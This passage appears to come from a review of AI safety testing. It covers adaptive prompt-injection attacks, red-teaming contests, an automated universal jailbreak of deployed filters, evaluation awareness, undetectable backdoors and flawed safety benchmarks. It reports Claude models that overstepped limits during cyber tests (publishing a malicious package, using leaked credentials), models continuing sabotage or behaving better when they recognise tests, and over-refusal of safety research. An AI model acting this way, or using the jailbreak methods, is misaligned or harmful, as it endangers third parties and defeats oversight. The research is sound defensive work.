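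Adaptive tests also depend more on the judge than fixed tests do. A fixed test only occasionally includes a case that the judge scores wrongly, but a search guided by the judge's scores may favour such cases. One attacker model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed no weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such errors.

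They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Between them, the participants beat all 40 challenges. On 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them could work on each case while the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

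A defence that somebody can beat may still stop most attackers, and some defences did make the contest harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

### An older lesson from image classifiers

The same thing had happened earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of published defences with attacks designed for them. Many of the defences had hidden the gradients that standard attacks follow without eliminating the pictures that fooled the classifier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke another set in 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, describes the adaptive testing of language-model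 defences as worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

One remedy that helped image classifiers was to generate new attacks throughout training, aimed at the classifier's current weaknesses. However, this protected the classifier only against the kinds of attack included in training.

### Public competitions

Competitions attract attackers with more varied skills than a single research team has. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gray Swan ran a month-long contest to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and reported that every model failed, with success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% per attempt. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks in this benchmark succeeded nearly 100% of the time across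 the agents tested. The contest rates are much lower because they average over everything participants tried, including weak attacks, while the benchmark drew on what the organisers had learned about which attacks work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the 8,648 successes could be variations on a few ideas.

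Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more information than most real attackers have. But a more skilled attacker with the same information might succeed more often. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to write attacks, on scenarios from the same competition. Against GPT-5.1, it found substantially more successful attacks than the human participants had. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

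Some attacks from the competition also worked on models that the participant had not targeted. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A fixed test made up of attacks on weak models therefore tends to make a robust model look safer than it is.

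Competitions could become less informative as models improve. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Fooling a chatbot once took little more than a talent for persuasion, and the most successful contestant in the original arena was a lawyer. Attacks on agents take more technical skill. If a future contest produces few successful attacks, it may be hard to tell whether the reason is stronger models or less skilled attackers.

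### An automated attack on filters in use

Two developers' filters seemed to be exceptions to this record of failure. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check requests and replies for certain dangerous subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that red-teamers had spent over 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most requests in a harmful category.

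UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published on 17 February 2026, describes an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for both these classifiers and the filter that screens messages to GPT-5. The only feedback it needed was whether the filter had blocked each message. Plain random search failed completely, even against basic filters, so the number of tries alone doesn't explain the method's success.

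The researchers scored replies to harmful questions by the specific technical details they contained. None of the questions had been used to develop the attack. Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic additional prompting. It took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against OpenAI's filter, the average score was 75.6%, and the attack took 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

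These prices leave out most of the work involved. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The accounts in the experiment were also exempt from bans. Both companies have since added countermeasures against this particular method.

### Bans, budgets and secrecy

Developers can reasonably object that no real attacker has unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort breaking it takes. They also distinguish between a code that would take more computing power to break than the world has and a defence that someone could break in a day on rented hardware. The objection hardly matters for many of the 12 defences, because breaking them took few resources. For example, the search typically needed only 14 queries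 to beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The objection is stronger against the institute's automated method. A customer who sent hundreds of thousands of messages and kept triggering the filter would probably lose the account long before finding a jailbreak. The institute agrees, and recommends that companies monitor patterns across many messages instead of judging each one separately. Its experiment is strong evidence that these filters were not enough by themselves, but it didn't measure how well the whole service, including bans, would have withstood the attack. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would cost more and might also look suspicious.

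Banning accounts does much less to stop prompt injection. Someone who hides instructions on a web page doesn't need an account with the company that runs the agent, and may be able to rehearse on a private copy. OpenAI's researchers tried this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in their office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

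Account bans are also useless when attackers run a model on their own computers. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI tests safeguards, notes in *State of Jailbreaks* that developers have made much less progress where attackers can alter the model itself. Davies credits the progress on models behind a company's service mainly to targeted investment in safeguards. But the team had still got past the safeguards of every model it tested, and its attacks had become more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

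### Defences that held in 2026

The clearest successes come from defences outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary code to check each reply before delivering it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

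*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A limit on the authority of injected text, enforced outside the model, held against all four families of adaptive attack, as expected from a mathematical proof. The defence inside the model stopped 94% of fixed attacks but did somewhat worse against adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues left a related group of defences out of their experiment. In these systems, the agent fixes its plan of action before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step. Attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the cases chosen. The finding that all 12 tested defences could be broken therefore doesn't apply to these designs.

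Such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant that has to read an email to learn what to do next can't plan every step beforehand. Program code is also much better at checking for a password than for harmful advice. It could easily stop the theatre's chatbot from printing the murderer's surname, but would probably miss a description such as "the one with the limp".

Some models have also become harder to attack. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded in under 4% of attempts on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. None of the human attacks from that competition worked on GPT-5.6 either. This is progress, but the human attacks were by then a fixed test, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. On especially strong attacks and unfamiliar settings that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between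 just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Adaptive search succeeded on 9.7% to 12.1% of the prompts each model answered, so the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in recent models. These rates are far below those for the 12 defences, but the search was general-purpose, and an attack designed for these models might do better.

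Other reports of success use the word "adaptive" for much weaker tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses it for adding well-known injection phrases to existing jailbreaks and for swapping words for synonyms. *DoubtProbe* (2026) does test attackers that respond to the defended system, but they are three existing programs, none designed with this defence in mind. The least successful achieved 4% of its goals, and the other two found more weaknesses.

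*WARD* (2026) describes a more demanding test of a guard for web agents. The guard became steadily harder to beat as it trained against an adaptive attacker. *WARD* also tested it against a different attacker on different tasks. This second test matters more because a guard can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming robust to other attackers.

### What a search can miss

The best attack a tester finds can't succeed more often than the best possible attack, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. A better search can raise that bound, but it can't show how far the bound remains below the worst case. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". After 2,000 people failed to win the email challenge, Willison likewise warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

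A system can get an almost perfect test result and still be vulnerable if the developer tests it only with outdated attack methods. In *ASPIRE* (2026), three existing prompt injection methods succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on recent strong models. The paper's own method plans an attack around the agent's whole environment, including its tools and the places where outside text can enter, and found many kinds of successful attack.

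Search programs can also keep producing the same few kinds of attack. Once an attacker model finds an attack that works, training rewards it for using that attack again. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured how much the attacks for each goal differed. Over three training runs, the average difference fell by 35% to 40%, while the attacks continued to work. *PIPETTE* (2026) suggests that collecting more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, since they may repeat the same few strategies.

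Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks to a model's training, most of them variations on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often ended up using a narrow class of strategies, and that training it against several models at once encouraged more variety.

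Trying varied prompts doesn't help find failures that have no near misses. If a secret password unlocks the theatre's chatbot, every wrong guess gets the same refusal, so even a skilled attacker has to find the password by luck.

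## What if a model behaves differently when it is tested?

Suppose the theatre's staff test their chatbot with messages that all carry the label "staging server". The chatbot never names the murderer in the test. After release the label disappears, and the chatbot names the murderer the first time any customer asks, without any attack.

The test failed to predict real use because the chatbot behaves differently in the two, which could have several causes. The chatbot may recognise the label as a sign of a test and behave better because of it. The label may change the replies in a way unrelated to testing, for example by making them shorter. Or the chatbot may misbehave only when a message contains a hidden trigger, such as a code word, that no test message contained.

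### How often models recognise tests

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and any change in behaviour that follows. Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of this in 2024. During a test of how well it could find information in a text, it said that somebody might have inserted the material to see whether it was paying attention.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether somebody would use the answer or grade it. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic,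 OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate comparison, about half of the answers from six models labelled real coding conversations as tests, though the question itself may have prompted some of these errors. But if a model behaves well whenever it takes a conversation for a test, and often makes that mistake in real use, its test results will represent its usual behaviour better than its recognition score suggests.

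A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The usual evidence for unprompted recognition is what the model writes in its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the model's training. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when reasoning in writing, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These mentions don't establish that the models concluded they were being tested, since they often raised the possibility and later reasoned as though the situation was real.

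Counting mentions also misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve this, because its answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Even so, mentions can be frequent enough to undermine an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

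### What recognition does to behaviour

Recognising that it is being tested undermines a test of a model only if it changes what the model does. Researchers check for this by varying how much a situation looks like a test while keeping everything else the same.

The simplest way is to tell the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation, measured bias fell greatly in almost every model. The models can't have been treating the original prompts fully as tests, or the note would have made little difference. (The note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which may have worked partly as a request to be careful.)

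A second method is *steering*, or strengthening or weakening a concept in the model's internal activity while it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that steering Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the concepts Anthropic weakened included "fake or suspicious content", and the results moved towards those of the older Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5's good record in these tests therefore probably depended partly on recognising them. It is hard to say how much, because a model with a weaker sense of what is suspicious may also be less careful in general.

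Other results conflict. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such mentions had little effect on behaviour. It also cites one by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the rate of complying with requests differed by more than 1% between settings for only five of 25 models.

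Studies that rely on a model's mentions of a test may underestimate how much recognising the test affects its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a harmless kind of label to their code more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap of 7% between the settings remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. The experiment shows that a gap can remain without detectable mentions of a test, but not how common such gaps are, because the researchers trained the models to behave this way.

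A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A test could therefore overstate a model's harm rate as well as understate it.

### When the setting changes the behaviour

A test setting can also change a model's behaviour for reasons other than the model recognising the test. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues studied this for the institute in *Propensity Inference* (April 2026). They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, an assistant picks out messages for a chief executive, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

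Six of the twelve features, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals, would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date, the wording of instructions and the amount of irrelevant material. Each group explained about half of the variation in behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* puts the effect of a stated goal, or of a conflict of goals, at roughly a factor of 1.5.

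Irrelevant material increased unwanted behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. Assuming that real workplaces contain a lot of irrelevant material, a test with little of it would therefore understate unwanted behaviour in Anthropic's models and overstate it in Meta's.

These results don't show how often models behave in unwanted ways in real use. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unwanted behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This is one reason Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in the rate rather than the rate itself. Some of the behaviour was also fairly innocent. In one scenario, the unwanted act was failing to send an urgent email, often because the model had stopped to ask the user a question. The study also couldn't fully separate the effect of the setting from the effect of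 recognising a test, since several of the same features changed how often Claude models mentioned tests.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was given a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The error gave the tests real consequences, which testers can't normally arrange.

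Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

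The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

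Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with small changes. When there were stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

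Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model engaged with the target in 69% of replays. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns in between. The incidents came from runs of 10 to 34 hours, so a short test could easily overstate how well a model keeps to its instructions.

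Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in its reasoning. This time the model was right, so it is hard to know from these results what the newer models would do on the real internet.

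The incidents weaken the common excuse that a model misbehaved in a test only because it knew that nothing was real. A model can wrongly believe that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did for hours. The incidents don't show that such behaviour is common. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, but Anthropic is judging its own products and has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. Such behaviour doesn't require a configuration error either. In tests where UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, it found 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

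### Triggers that no test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a particular trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of inputs and outputs will find.

The construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a short code for a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a public key. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier, for instance one that approves or rejects loans, and adds a signature check. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the system gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

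A tester could tell this system from the honest one only by sending an input with a valid signature. Anyone who could find such an input without the key could forge signatures. So if forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is infeasible too. Even seeing the supplier use the backdoor wouldn't help a tester trigger it on a new input, because each signature is valid for only one message.

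The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It covers only efficient testers, because one with unlimited computing power could try every signature. The theorem is about classifiers, although the same check would work if it were wrapped around a chatbot. It concerns backdoors that somebody plants deliberately, and isn't evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.

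Testers could also notice the signature check by inspecting this system's code. The paper also describes backdoors that remain hidden from people who can see the whole model, but only for particular training methods and under stronger assumptions. A buyer can also alter inputs slightly before the system reads them, which would usually invalidate a signature but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

### One policy for every prompt

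The zero-failure bound assumes that each prompt is an independent chance to see a failure. Kaur points out that this assumption is false if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested. All the replies then depend on that policy, which limits how much we can learn from them, however many prompts we use.

Suppose an unacceptable system has a probability g of recognising the test as a whole and behaving perfectly throughout. Otherwise it fails on a share p of prompts. The probability that it passes a test of n prompts is

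g + (1 − g)(1 − p)^n,

which never falls below g. A clean result can therefore shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of at most 1/g. Take a harm rate of 1% and compare it with a system that never fails. If g is zero, 520 clean prompts shift the odds 186-fold. If g is 20%, they shift them 4.9-fold, and a million prompts would shift them only 5-fold. For a system with an undetectable backdoor, g is practically 1, so a clean result tells us nothing about whether the backdoor is there.

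More prompts do help if the model recognises them one at a time. If it independently recognises 90% of them and behaves well on those, a 1% harm rate looks like 0.1%, and the tester needs about ten times as many prompts to detect it. The tester can't tell from a clean result which of these situations applies or how large g is, and needs another kind of evidence to find out.

### More realistic tests

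For its 2025 tests, the institute adapted Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the user and the environment for another. The researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took tasks from their staff's use of Claude Code, ran them in the simulation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

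The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, mainly because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that models' recognition of tests depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Better simulation can't fix this, but Souly and colleagues observe that if a model received such tasks in real use, it would suspect a test there too, so the test would still be representative.

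Neither round of UK AISI's tests found a model that sabotaged research unprompted. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers the second round, in April 2026, which put four newer Claude models through 297 scenarios. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so the institute can't rule out that they behaved better because they recognised the test. The institute also started the models partway through another model's sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A model may never meet this situation in practice, but it revealed a difference that the unprompted test missed.

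One behaviour seen in testing also appeared in real work. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the 2025 tests, and it twice refused to help the institute's staff with their own safety research. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but most test results are never checked against real work at all.

Tests are harder to make realistic when the agent can explore its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

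### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model avoids invented tasks and predicted changes in common kinds of bad behaviour well. Replays may still contain traces of the earlier model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with the tested model's own, models still rated conversations that had begun with Claude as less test-like than those that had begun with GPT or Gemini models. This should be less of a problem for developers who replay conversations from their own earlier models. But past conversations contain few examples of the rare, high-stakes situations that the institute's scenarios were meant to cover.

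### Evidence from inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly classified current safety tests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a similar internal distinction in all six open-weight models it examined.

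These probe results may be weaker evidence than they seem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on prompts written more freely. A probe that detects multiple-choice questions would seem to perform well on most benchmarks. Steering provides better evidence because researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the effect, but outside testers seldom have the access it requires. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the PyPI incident. It found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than this analysis.

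### Monitoring after release

Monitoring tracks how a model behaves in real use, so nobody has to infer this from a test. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three. Testers switch such filters off to measure what a model can do. A separate check on Claude Code's actions would have stopped two of the incidents.

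A third monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the PyPI incident. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled it too. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Reviewing records finds real failures, but only after they have happened. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

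## When can the safety scores of two systems be compared?

Models that recognise a safety test may look safer on it than they are. A developer might still use the test to argue that one model is safer than another, because a flaw that shifts both scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison therefore seems easier to defend than a claim about how safe either model is.

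Two systems' safety scores can be compared despite a flawed judge if the judge's errors affect both scores equally. Suppose a theatre wants a chatbot that won't reveal the murderer in its play, and it asks two chatbots the same 100 questions. Each names the murderer twice. The theatre's judge flags any reply containing the murderer's surname, so it also flags harmless cast lists. If each chatbot prints five cast lists, both score 7% instead of the correct 2%, but the theatre still correctly concludes that they are equally safe. If only one of them prints cast lists, the scores are 7% and 2%, and the theatre wrongly concludes that one chatbot is safer.

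Evaluation awareness may also affect the two systems' scores differently, since newer models are better at recognising tests than older models from the same company. A new version could score better than the old one partly for that reason.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two scores can be fairly compared if the quantities they are meant to measure are worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each score is a valid measurement of its quantity. Medical researchers wouldn't call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, but comparisons of this kind are common in safety testing.

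### One try against 392

For example, Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat in a 2023 study. Their own attack, Generation Exploitation, left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks words. It succeeded on 89% of requests. The older attack, GCG, which takes 500 steps to build a nonsense ending for each request, succeeded on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

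The two attacks had very different numbers of tries. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge flagged that reply. For GCG, they collected a single reply to its final prompt. So 89% is roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, and 31% is how often a single reply is harmful. Depending on how failures are spread across requests, a single-try rate of 31% could become anything from 31% to nearly 100% after 392 tries. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG builds along the way and counting a success if any of them works.

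Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline of sending each plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a very high temperature, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu's study. The judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%.

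The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so we can't say which is really higher. Some of the 83% may also be false alarms, which accumulate over 50 tries. Even so, a jailbreak that scores below 60% in 50 tries has not been shown to add anything beyond repeated trying.

Comparing two systems' failure rates against prompt injections means little unless both tests allowed the same number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was about 13 times as high when attackers had 100 attempts as when they had one.

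### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

A comparison can also fail because the requests don't test safety. Even when asked once, plainly, the models that Chu and colleagues tested answered between 31% and 52% of the "harmful" requests, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

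They checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy at the time. Fully answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, fully answering two others clearly would not have, and the remaining seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Many of those successes may have been answers that OpenAI's policy allowed.

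On requests like these, a system that refuses to discuss politics at all will rank above one that follows the policy correctly. Sending both systems identical requests doesn't fix this, because the flaw favours whichever system refuses more.

Ranking hazards by how often a model fails on them has a related problem. If a model fails on 30% of requests about fraud and 10% of requests about weapons, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud requests may be better disguised. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two failure rates would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what users send, since it would then show which harm occurs more often in use.

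Using the same procedure for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, and it is not always necessary. If the theatre trains its new chatbot on the hundred questions it uses for testing, the old and new versions' scores no longer measure the same thing, even though both versions face the same test. To compare its English chatbot with its French one, the theatre has to ask them different questions, but the definition of a harmful reply must stay the same.

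### When the judge treats two systems differently

The cast lists are an example of a judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another. The relation that the Rogan–Gladen correction uses shows the effect:

observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Here a is the true harm rate, the *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

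Suppose the judge catches the same share of harmful replies from both systems (its true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). The observed gap between the systems' rates of harmful replies is then the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, if the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six. The order of the two systems is still correct as long as the judge flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones.

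It fails if the error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each:

| | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse, although the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. A developer who reports only the judge's overall accuracy can't rule this out.

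Real judges do have such biases. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Other studies have found that models used as judges favour their own replies. In *HarmBench*, success rates fell as the tested model wrote longer replies. Adding text to the end of a harmful reply seldom makes it harmless, so the judge's errors probably depend on length. That would bias any comparison between systems whose replies differ in length.

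Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored one attack on two older Claude models with two judges:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet scores as less safe than the other model with one judge and much safer with the other judge. If each judge had the same error rates on both models and did better than guessing, the two judges would rank the models in the same order, except by chance. So at least one judge probably had different error rates on the two models, and the scores don't show which judge it was.

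### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, keeps much more of the test constant than most earlier comparisons. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight systems 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They then disguised the same requests with 12 known jailbreak techniques and sent them again, but left one technique out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it. Each system's *resilience gap* is its rate of unsafe replies to the disguised requests minus its rate for the plain ones.

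On average, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three systems with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points. The five larger ones did much better, and three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning the judge flagged fewer replies when the requests were disguised.

A negative gap could mean that a system recognises jailbreaks and refuses them, that it didn't understand the disguised request, or that the judge didn't understand the reply. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. They note that a developer could also produce a negative gap by training a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts.

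The gap is also a poor way to rank systems by safety. If a jailbreak lowers one system's rate of unsafe replies from 30% to 28% and raises another's from 2% to 10%, the first system has the better gap, but it gives unsafe replies more often with or without the jailbreak.

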